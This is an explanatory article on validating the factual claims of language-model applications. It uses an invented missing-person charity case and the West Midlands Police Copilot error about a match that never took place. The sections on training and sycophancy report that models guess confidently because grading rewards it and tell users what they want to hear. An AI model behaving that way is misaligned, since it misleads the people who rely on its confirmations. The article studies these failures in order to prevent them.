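# Output validation for factual claims in high-stakes language model applications

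## What a false confirmation is and what it can cost

Output validation means checking what a language model has written before a person relies on it or another program acts on it. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies, charities and public bodies build applications on such models, and some of these applications tell people facts, such as that a search has found a missing person, that two records belong to the same patient, or that a payment has gone through. If such a claim is made up, it can lead to an innocent person being jailed or a family mourning someone who is alive.

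A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that nothing available to the model supports. A statement is grounded when the documents, records or tool results supplied to the model support it. A grounded statement can still be false, as when a model repeats the wrong ward that a clerk typed into a hospital register.

A false confirmation is a reply that presents an event, an identity, a match, a completed action or an absence as established when the evidence does not establish it. False confirmations and hallucinations overlap, but a wrong figure for the boiling point of ethanol is only a hallucination. A reply that identifies a patient from weak evidence is a false confirmation even if the identification is correct, because it presents a guess as established.

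### How an application produces a reply

In this invented case, after a flood, a charity runs an assistant that helps people look for missing relatives. A woman writes that she is looking for her brother, Daniel Osei, born 14 March 1985.

The charity's software first assembles a prompt, the whole text that the model receives. The prompt contains the charity's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the sister's latest message. The software may also search a store of documents and add passages that look relevant, perhaps from a page on how hospitals register people who arrive without papers. Engineers call these added passages retrieved documents.

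So far the prompt contains nothing about Daniel beyond what his sister typed. To look him up, the model writes a tool call, a request for other software to run a search or take another action and return the result. The surrounding software runs the search, adds the result to the prompt, and can keep its own record of the call, known as a tool receipt. Here the search returns one register entry, R-2207: "D. Osei, male, about 40, admitted to St Anne's Hospital, 3 June 2026".

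The model then generates its reply: "We have found your brother. He is at St Anne's Hospital." The entry influences the reply, but generation includes no separate step that compares the finished sentences with the entry.

A validator has to make that comparison afterwards. A validator is a program or model that inspects a finished reply and passes, blocks, changes or escalates it before anyone acts on it. It may use a deny-list, which is a list of words or statements that the system must not produce. The charity could enforce a ban on "we have found" by writing it into the prompt, stopping the model from choosing those words during generation, or searching the finished text for them.

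Any output that passes validation goes to the sister. A program may also act on it without a human reading it, for example by changing Daniel's status from "missing" to "located" and taking him off the searchers' list.

### What record R-2207 supports

According to the register, St Anne's admitted a man named D. Osei, aged about 40, on 3 June 2026. The assistant could safely repeat this as long as it attributed the claim to the register. The sex, surname, initial and age fit Daniel, who turned 41 in March 2026. They would fit a David or Dennis Osei of 38 equally well, and the entry has no date of birth to tell these men apart.

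The entry also doesn't show where the patient is now. It records an admission, and since then the hospital may have discharged or transferred him, or he may have died. Even if the man is Daniel, the record doesn't support the claim "He is at St Anne's Hospital."

R-2207 also does not show that the patient is somebody else. The sister has a real lead, which a call to the hospital might confirm or rule out, but the assistant's reply presents it as a finding.

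### Four kinds of false confirmation

False confirmations differ in what they claim, and so in the evidence that could expose them. All four of these examples could come from the charity's assistant:

- An event that did not happen: "St Anne's discharged your brother on 5 June," when the hospital discharged nobody of that name.
- Two records wrongly presented as one person: "The D. Osei at St Anne's is your brother Daniel," when the patient is David Osei.
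- An action or check wrongly presented as done: "I have phoned the ward and confirmed his date of birth," when nobody made a call.
- A wrong "no match found": "No hospital in the area has admitted your brother," when the search covered one hospital out of six.

The charity can tell from its own logs that the phone call never took place, but it needs a further fact about the patient to tell whether D. Osei is Daniel. A wrong "no match found" is easy to overlook because it sounds cautious, even though it is a claim about every place the search should have covered. A search that broke down may return an empty list, just like one that ran properly and found nobody. If the sister reads that no hospital has her brother, she may start asking at mortuaries.

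### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

West Midlands Police, an English force, provides a well-documented case of an invented event. The force was preparing for a Europa League football match in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, later told Parliament that the council made the decision on the group's advice, and that the group acted on a police recommendation.

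The ban drew heavy public criticism, and the group met again on 24 October with a written police report to consider. In it, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other. West Ham beat Olympiakos of Greece 1–0 that evening, according to Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, whose remarks appear in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*.

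Craig Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, traced the error in a letter to MPs. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI search tool, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The result was emailed the same day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for tactics, and was included in his plan. The intelligence manager presented it to a meeting of senior commanders on 17 September. It then went into the report for the advisory group, dated 23 October.

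The sentence went from an email to a plan, a briefing and then a report in about seven weeks. Nobody removed it, though a list of West Ham's results would have shown within a minute that it was false. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), attributed this partly to how the force compiled the report. Some of the material had never gone through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report.

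#### The denials and the admission

MPs asked about the match at two hearings before receiving a correct answer. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes both exchanges. On 1 December 2025 Guildford attributed the sentence to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had been found through a Google search. The force's football officer had run a Google search, but the intelligence manager had also used Copilot.

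Guildford also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report. But another interviewee from the force named Copilot as the source and called the error "an AI hallucination". Guildford admitted the use of Copilot in a letter to the committee, which Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) printed on 14 January. He apologised and wrote that he had learned of the Copilot search only on Friday 9 January.

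The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not examining the evidence after MPs had asked him directly about AI. The head of the force did not learn where the information came from until four months after the search. Once someone has copied an AI tool's answer into an email or a plan, its wording may not show where it came from.

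#### The report's other claims

The West Ham match is the first of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the written report. The other seven concern the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, which did take place. In these, the police mostly exaggerated or garbled real events. They wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. The Dutch police knew of one person who went into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

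The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query, though its account does not establish where each one came from. Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption", a kind of error that people also make without software.

The invented match did not by itself cause the ban. The advisory group decided on 16 October, eight days before it received the written report, and Cooke found none of the listed errors in the force's oral briefing that day. The committee called the police's view of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point". The sentences about West Ham that Lord Mann quoted contain no allegation of trouble at the supposed match, so they added little to the case against the fans. Cooke saw confirmation bias in the force's readiness to accept material that fitted what it already expected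 of Maccabi's supporters.

Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they settled on their recommendation. The group's chair also intended the meeting of 24 October to be "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", based on the written report, and the ban stayed in place.

#### The consequences for the force

Mahmood declared that she had no confidence in Guildford's leadership, and he retired, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026). The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, had opened an investigation in January. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it had told five people it was investigating their conduct. Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member face allegations of gross misconduct, and two other senior officers face allegations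 of misconduct.

The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. At the time of that announcement, the IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and it stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow. It has since written to police chiefs about the wider use of AI. IOPC director general Rachel Watson warned that where a force's AI policy is unclear, staff who use AI to speed up a task may commit misconduct without knowing it.

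The inspectorate's full report followed in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around intelligence work done with AI. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and always treat the resulting material as needing human verification. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The call for human verification is sensible but incomplete, since people handled the West Ham sentence at every stage after Copilot produced it. They had no explicit duty to compare it with a specific source, such as a fixture list.

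### What makes a use high-stakes

The West Ham sentence would have harmed nobody in an argument between two football fans. A use becomes high-stakes when people act on the reply quickly, the action is hard to reverse, and the person affected cannot see or contest the claim.

A supporter who missed the match in Birmingham cannot attend it later, even after an apology. The harm to the Osei family would be much more serious. If the sister believes the reply, she may call off the search and tell her parents that Daniel is safe while he lies unidentified somewhere else. A later correction would not recover the lost days or restore her parents' peace of mind.

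A program that changes Daniel's status to "located" does so within a second of the reply, which leaves nobody time to notice a mistake. But having time does not ensure that a mistake is caught, since West Midlands Police had seven weeks to check and did not use them.

The fans had no way to challenge a police report that they had not seen. The Sunday Times obtained a copy and published doubts about its accuracy in late November, more than two weeks after the match. When MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked for the full risk assessment, the force did not include it in its reply of 21 November. People held in custody after a false face recognition match have also struggled to challenge evidence they had not seen.

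Daniel's sister can read the assistant's reply but not the register, so she has no reason to suspect that the entry lacks a date of birth. The charity could reduce the potential harm without changing the model by showing her the wording of R-2207 and keeping Daniel on the search list until the hospital has confirmed who its patient is.

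## Why language models confirm things they have not established

The charity's assistant told Daniel's sister, "We have found your brother," when it had only a possible lead. The way developers train and grade language models helps explain why.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions and avoid falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why pretraining produces false statements and why post-training fails to remove them all. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

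### Writing a true statement is harder than recognising one

Kalai and colleagues set out to show that a language model that closely matches the full range of its training text will still make errors, even if that text contains none. A model could avoid stating falsehoods by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only repeating passages from error-free documents, but it would fail at pretraining, which rewards matching the full range of the text.

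"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with a task easier than generating text, which is judging whether a statement is valid. In its imagined test, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model counts as judging a statement valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

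The theorem links the two tasks:

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements it misjudges. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with the probability the training text gives them.

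The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to classify an error as valid. The model then gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. The second is to classify valid statements as invalid. A calibrated model gives the statements below the 1/|E| threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can take up little of that probability, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

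A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose that the training text never mentions a woman's birthday, and that a model with no option to abstain spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, but that date makes up half the test. Therefore err_iiv is one half, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is also 99.7%, since it gives a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

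### Facts that appear once

Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because many documents mention it. An ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. Nobody can count the facts missing from a collection of text, but Alan Turing devised an estimate for a similar problem. The share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something not seen before.

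Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in it appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the number of training examples grows. For a calibrated model, they lower the minimum from 20% to about 15% with ten million examples, and to about 8% with one million.

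The proof assumes error-free training text and test questions that resemble those in training. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which follows no pattern and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors under real conditions. Calibration is the assumption most likely to fail in a finished product. Pretraining encourages calibration, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities, but post-training can undo it. The paper reprints a chart showing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training with reinforcement learning.

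The theorem gives only a minimum rate of hallucination, and other causes can add to it. It does not easily explain why models often invent references to published research, since websites, CVs and other papers usually mention a paper many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted link between hallucinations, facts seen once and calibration.

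The theorem explains why language models tend to confirm things they have not established, but the charity cannot use it to calculate how often this will happen. St Anne's admitted D. Osei on 3 June 2026, so a model trained before then could not have learned of the admission in training. The model can read about it in the register entry, but it cannot work out from patterns in language whether the D stands for Daniel or David.

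### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases. According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student taking such an exam, scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. This is also true of a model that can search documents when the search doesn't settle the question.

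"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so models tend to keep habits that raise scores, such as guessing when unsure.

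Grading by accuracy alone can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a ranking by accuracy would favour o4-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and abstained on most of the rest.

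Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question. A correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is higher than abstaining only when p is greater than t.

Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of being right that D. Osei is Daniel:

| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for confirming the match | Score for abstaining |
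|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain grading) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The last average is 0.6 − (0.4 × 9). (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.) Under plain grading, the assistant gains by telling the sister that her brother has been found, even though it would be wrong four times in ten.

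When Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to the SimpleQA questions, the four leading models they tested abstained more often as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose. But the models still answered too often. With a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by abstaining every time.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Critics and followers of this theory disagree about how much it establishes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of wrong answers without separating them by experiment. A model may be unable to retrieve the fact, or training may have rewarded it for not abstaining. The study aims to separate these causes by comparing obscure questions that have real answers with questions that have none. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both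 cases, but the honest reply differs. The study is meant to complement the theory, not correct it. Separating the causes matters in practice because better grading would do little to reduce errors that come from a lack of knowledge.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. The proof pairs each possible model with a question and defines the correct answer as something other than that model's output, so every model gets at least one question wrong. OpenAI rejects this conclusion in its research summary *Why language models hallucinate*, arguing that a model can abstain when uncertain.

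Much of this dispute is about definitions. In the proof, any output that differs from the defined answer is a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", even though that reply does not mislead the relative who receives it. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that cannot hallucinate in the ordinary sense because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and abstains on everything else. The impossibility proof is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises zero errors on every possible question. But it does not show how often a model will fail on the questions people actually ask, so it gives little basis for expecting any particular number of false matches.

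### What happens inside the model

Before a model writes the first word of a reply, it computes a score for every word that could come first. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used these scores to study how a model answers when it should abstain. They collected the words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and treated all other words as the start of an answer. They then subtracted the highest score among the abstaining words from the highest among the answering words. A positive result means that the model leans towards answering. The direction of the lean matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

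The researchers tested ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used three sets of questions, each including some with no supported answer. In the first set, those questions have no definite answer. In the second, they come with a passage that leaves the answer out. In the third, they require several documents, one of which the researchers withheld. The passage questions most resemble the charity's case, where the assistant has an entry that lacks the deciding detail.

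On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. But the lean was consistently weaker than on answerable questions, so the models' internal activity carried some signal that an answer was missing.

To find out why that signal often had too little effect, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of a model. They first tuned the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. Then, in separate runs, they applied pressure to open every gate and to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close promoted answering, and those whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open promoted abstention. Most gates followed the pressure. In the median model, only 5.2% of the components affected the decision enough to resist it.

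A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In the study, the components that promote answering were concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that promote abstention mostly acted late, after a lean towards answering had built up. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced wrongly given answers by about a third but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate the wrongly given answers, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold brought unnecessary abstentions close to zero.

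Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier analyses that trace some hallucinations to misfiring circuits for entity recognition, the parts of a model that respond to particular people, places or things. In Daniel's case, recognising the name Osei would be no evidence about the patient at St Anne's.

The researchers also trained a small classifier on the components they had found. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own lean, and it cut unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. A charity that rents a commercial model usually could not use this method because it cannot see the model's internal activity. The study also does not cover wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as naming the wrong ward when the register gives the right one.

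### A question that expects yes

Daniel's sister hopes to hear that the charity has found her brother. Her message gives his name and date of birth, and the register lists a man whose details partly match. A reply identifying that man as Daniel is a natural continuation of the text and the answer she wants.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Post-training can encourage it. Developers often ask people to rate replies, then adjust the model towards the replies they prefer. If the raters favour agreement, the model will agree more often, whether or not the user is right. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* attributes sycophancy to this kind of training and warns scientists that when a researcher presents an interpretation and asks for feedback, the model tends to agree, which adds to the researcher's own confirmation bias. The sister's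 message is similar because it offers an identity for the assistant to confirm.

A question can also contain a false assumption. For instance, an answer to the West Midlands Police query about Maccabi's last UK match had to supply an opponent and a date unless it questioned the premise. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models often failed to abstain from answering questions with false premises or missing context. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem.

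#### Why fluent wording is no evidence

An invented answer can be as detailed and well written as a true one. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for context or an "I don't know".

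The theory of pretraining explains why a model can write fluently but inaccurately. A model learns grammar well because grammar follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but the meaning of a rare abbreviation follows no such pattern. A model can therefore state an unsupported fact in a faultless sentence, so readers cannot judge a claim's accuracy by how well it is written. After a failed search, a model may also invent a result and report it just as fluently.

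Users who can't check a model's answer have only its wording to judge it by. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that hallucinations are hard to detect when the model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise, and that later tool calls or transactions can amplify them.

A measured confidence score is more informative than the prose a model writes. A developer can ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and compare the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". The developer still has to check those probabilities against known answers, because a model that assigns 90% to "True" may be right much less than 90% of the time.

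### Training models to abstain

If grading teaches models to guess, a different reward might teach them to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The reward follows the same logic as the confidence target. At a target of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong answer scores −0.85, and abstaining scores 0.

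The study compared two approaches. The first used reinforcement learning to change the model itself, training it on the rewards its own replies received. The study ran four variants of this training three times each. The second approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate whether each finished answer was correct. The system showed the answer only if that estimate exceeded the target, which makes the selector a kind of validator.

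Reinforcement learning produced no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 training questions, so the result does not rule out success at a larger scale. The selector did better on TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. A partial human review of the automatic grading supported the finding.

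The improvement did not carry over fully to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The selector still beat the confidence filter there but scored below a system that always abstained. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA alone and did not adjust it for NQ-Open. A charity would take a similar risk if it bought a validator tuned on general knowledge and used it on hospital registers.

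### How often models are wrong

Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, according to Kalai and colleagues, but they remain high on difficult questions. The table gives SimpleQA results for the four models they queried in February 2026, whose makers have all released newer models since. It also shows the effect of a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated by subtraction from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

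| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes both times. It also removed some of every model's correct answers, so a developer competing on accuracy might leave it out.

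The same models can look far safer on another task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown and Grok 4 did so for 96.0%, though each had answered nearly half of the SimpleQA questions wrong. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species were described as if they were real.

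Instructions can change the rate just as sharply. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on SimpleQA, its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. An application's prompt, and the records and conversation that accompany each question, may also raise or lower the rate.

The share of replies that are unsupported confirmations also depends on how many searches the records cannot settle. Suppose that the charity's model wrongly confirms 27% of such matches, the average in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. If the records cannot settle 5% of searches, just over 1% of all replies will be unsupported confirmations. After a flood, when hospitals admit many people without papers, that 5% might rise to 60%, and about 16% of the same model's replies would be unsupported confirmations.

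## Deciding what the system may say and on what evidence

A validator can enforce only written rules. Before the charity checks any reply to Daniel's sister, it has to decide which statements the assistant may make, what evidence each one needs, how to word it and who may issue it. These decisions form a specification that guides the prompt, the software checks and the staff who handle difficult cases.

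### Listing the statements that matter

Starting from actions is easier than starting from sentences. The charity asks what a relative, a caseworker or a program might do after reading a reply, then works back to the statement that would prompt that action. The sister might call off her search or start asking at mortuaries, and a program might remove Daniel from the searchers' list. The office's opening hours would prompt nothing so serious, so the charity can leave them off its list of high-stakes statements.

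The reply "We have found your brother. He is at St Anne's Hospital" contains two consequential claims, one about the man's identity and one about where he is now, and each needs its own evidence.

The charity may decide to prohibit some statements, however they are worded. For example, it might bar the assistant from telling a family that somebody has died, and leave that to the police or the hospital.

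The table below continues the invented case and covers only the question of identity. A caseworker is a member of the charity's staff.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Permitted wording | Who may issue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_incomplete` | The tool receipt shows an error or a time-out | "The search did not finish, so we cannot say yet whether this register lists your brother." | Code |
| `no_record_found` | The tool receipt shows a completed search with no results | "No record found in this register as of 9:00." | Code |
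| `some_details_shared` | Surname and first initial agree, and no other detail conflicts | "A record shares some details with your brother: D. Osei, male, about 40, admitted to St Anne's on 3 June. It gives no date of birth, so we do not know whether this is him." | Code |
| `under_review` | A detail conflicts, or the result fits no other row | "A caseworker is looking at the search results and will contact you." | Code |
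| `identity_confirmed` | Hospital staff have checked the patient's full name and date of birth with him or against a document | "Staff at St Anne's confirmed at 11:40 that their patient is Daniel Osei, born 14 March 1985." | A caseworker, who logs the staff member's name and the time |
| `identity_ruled_out` | Hospital staff have established that the patient is someone else | "Staff at St Anne's have told us that this patient is not your brother." | A caseworker, with the same log entry |

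The wording for an empty search names one register and one time, since the search covered nothing else. The evidence rule also has to specify how the software searches. If it searches only for the exact name "Daniel Osei", it will miss R-2207, and the assistant will report no record even though the lead is in the register. A search for the surname and its common misspellings, combined with either the first name or the initial, would find it.

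R-2207 gets the verdict `some_details_shared`. The charity has to decide what ages count as "about 40", and five years either way would include Daniel at 41. A record with his full name and date of birth would be a far stronger lead, but under this specification it gets the same verdict until the hospital has checked, because a clerk might have copied those details from a list of missing people. A record with a conflicting detail goes to a caseworker instead of being discarded, since someone may have typed 1958 instead of 1985.

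The rule for `identity_confirmed` applies to people as well as software. A nurse who reads "D. Osei" off the same register over the phone has confirmed nothing new. The West Ham sentence would have failed a similar rule because no fixture list supported it.

### Keeping the verdict out of the model's prose

In the simplest design, the model reads the search result and writes the whole reply, so the verdict exists only as a phrase somewhere in a paragraph. A safer design stores the verdict in a separate field. For the sister's enquiry, the application might hold this:

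```
{
  "verdict": "some_details_shared",
  "record_id": "R-2207",
  "searched_at": "2026-06-04T09:00",
  "missing_details": ["date_of_birth"],
  "message": "You can ring the ward yourself, or we can..."
}
```

Ordinary code fills in everything except the message. It runs the search, compares the details and picks the verdict from the six permitted values. The application looks up the permitted sentence for that verdict and shows it to the sister unchanged. The model receives the verdict and writes only the text around the sentence, such as how to reach the hospital and what she might ask the ward. If a caseworker later hears from St Anne's, they change the verdict, which the model is not permitted to do.

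Using code to compare R-2207 with the sister's message takes the decision away from the model, the component most likely to get it wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that models can lean towards answering even when the evidence is missing. The code has no such bias, and its result doesn't depend on which answer the sister hopes for.

A closed set of values is also much easier to check than prose. English has countless ways to tell someone that her brother is in hospital, and a program that searches for them will miss some, but it can catch every verdict that isn't one of the six permitted values. Other software can use the verdict too. For example, the charity can let Daniel's status change to "located" only when the verdict is `identity_confirmed`, whatever the message contains.

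The design gives up some flexibility. Enquiries will include cases that nobody foresaw, and if no value fits well, staff or code will force the case into the nearest one. The design therefore includes `under_review`, which sends unusual cases to a person.

The model could still write "I'm so glad we could bring you this good news about Daniel" in the message, beneath a carefully worded sentence about shared details. The charity can forbid this in the prompt, but models do not always obey such rules, so the message needs its own checks.

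### What a schema check proves

A schema is a formal description of the fields that data must contain and the values that each field may take. The charity's schema could require one of the six listed verdicts, a record number made of "R-" and four digits, and a valid date and time. A schema check rejects any data that does not fit the schema. It would catch a verdict that was missing, misspelt or invented by the model, such as `probably_him`.

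The check proves only that the data has the right form, not that record R-2207 exists, that the search ran at 9:00 or that anyone at the hospital picked up a phone. If the charity lets the model fill in every field, the model could return `identity_confirmed` with an invented nurse's name and a plausible time, and the check would pass it because the data fits the schema.

A strict schema can even encourage a model to invent facts. If the schema requires a staff member's name with every confirmation, a model that outputs `identity_confirmed` must also supply a name, whether or not it is true. If the only options are "match" and "no match", the model cannot abstain. Some systems also restrict which words the model can generate so that its output always fits the schema, which means every false reply passes the schema check too.

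The format of a verdict is still worth checking, because a program that receives a malformed one may crash or fall back on a default. But whether the verdict is true depends on who or what filled in the field and on the evidence rule they followed.

### How the Justice Department limits fingerprint examiners

Forensic examiners faced a similar problem long before language models. They compare two marks and tell a court whether the same person made both, and the jury usually can't repeat the comparison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) specifies what the department's own fingerprint examiners may conclude. The department first approved such wording, along with a framework for monitoring testimony, in a memo titled *Approval of Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* (2018).

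An examiner who compares two prints may reach one of three conclusions: "source identification" (the prints came from the same source), "source exclusion" (they came from different sources) or "inconclusive". The examiner can abstain by choosing "inconclusive" when the prints have too little clear detail to decide.

The rules then forbid certain claims. An examiner may not:

- base an identification or exclusion on the "uniqueness" of the evidence;
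- use the terms "individualize" or "individualization" for a conclusion about the source;
- claim that two prints came from the same source to the exclusion of all others;
- claim that fingerprint examination is infallible or has a zero error rate;
- give a statistic or numerical probability, unless relevant and appropriate data support it;
- cite the number of examinations in his or her career as a direct measure of a conclusion's accuracy;
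- claim absolute or 100% certainty, or use phrases such as "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires them.

The department explains the first three bans by saying that a conclusion is ultimately the examiner's own decision and does not rest on a statistical measurement or a comparison with all other prints. Several of the bans would suit the charity's assistant with little change. The assistant should not show "95% match", which is a numerical probability, unless the charity has data on how often such matches are right. A record of 10,000 handled enquiries also does not show that this D. Osei is Daniel.

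The permitted term "source identification" means that the examiner considers the chance of two different sources negligible, but a juror could easily take it for the certainty that the rules forbid. The department's document standardises and defines the term, but examiners need not recite the definition in court, and the document cites no research on how jurors understand it.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science raised a more basic objection about the evidence. In comments on the proposed wording, which appear in Forensic Resources' *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reporting for Fingerprints*, it argued that examiners have no empirical basis for estimating how common a pattern in a print is, and concluded that they should not use the word "identification" at all. The 2020 version kept the term, which still rests on the examiner's opinion that he or she "would not expect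 to see" the same arrangement of features in a print from another source. The rules set no minimum number of features that must agree. The charity can do better because its evidence rule can name the exact details to compare.

The rules also have a limited reach. They do not bind state or local laboratories, as Forensic Resources points out.

### TransUnion and the "potential match"

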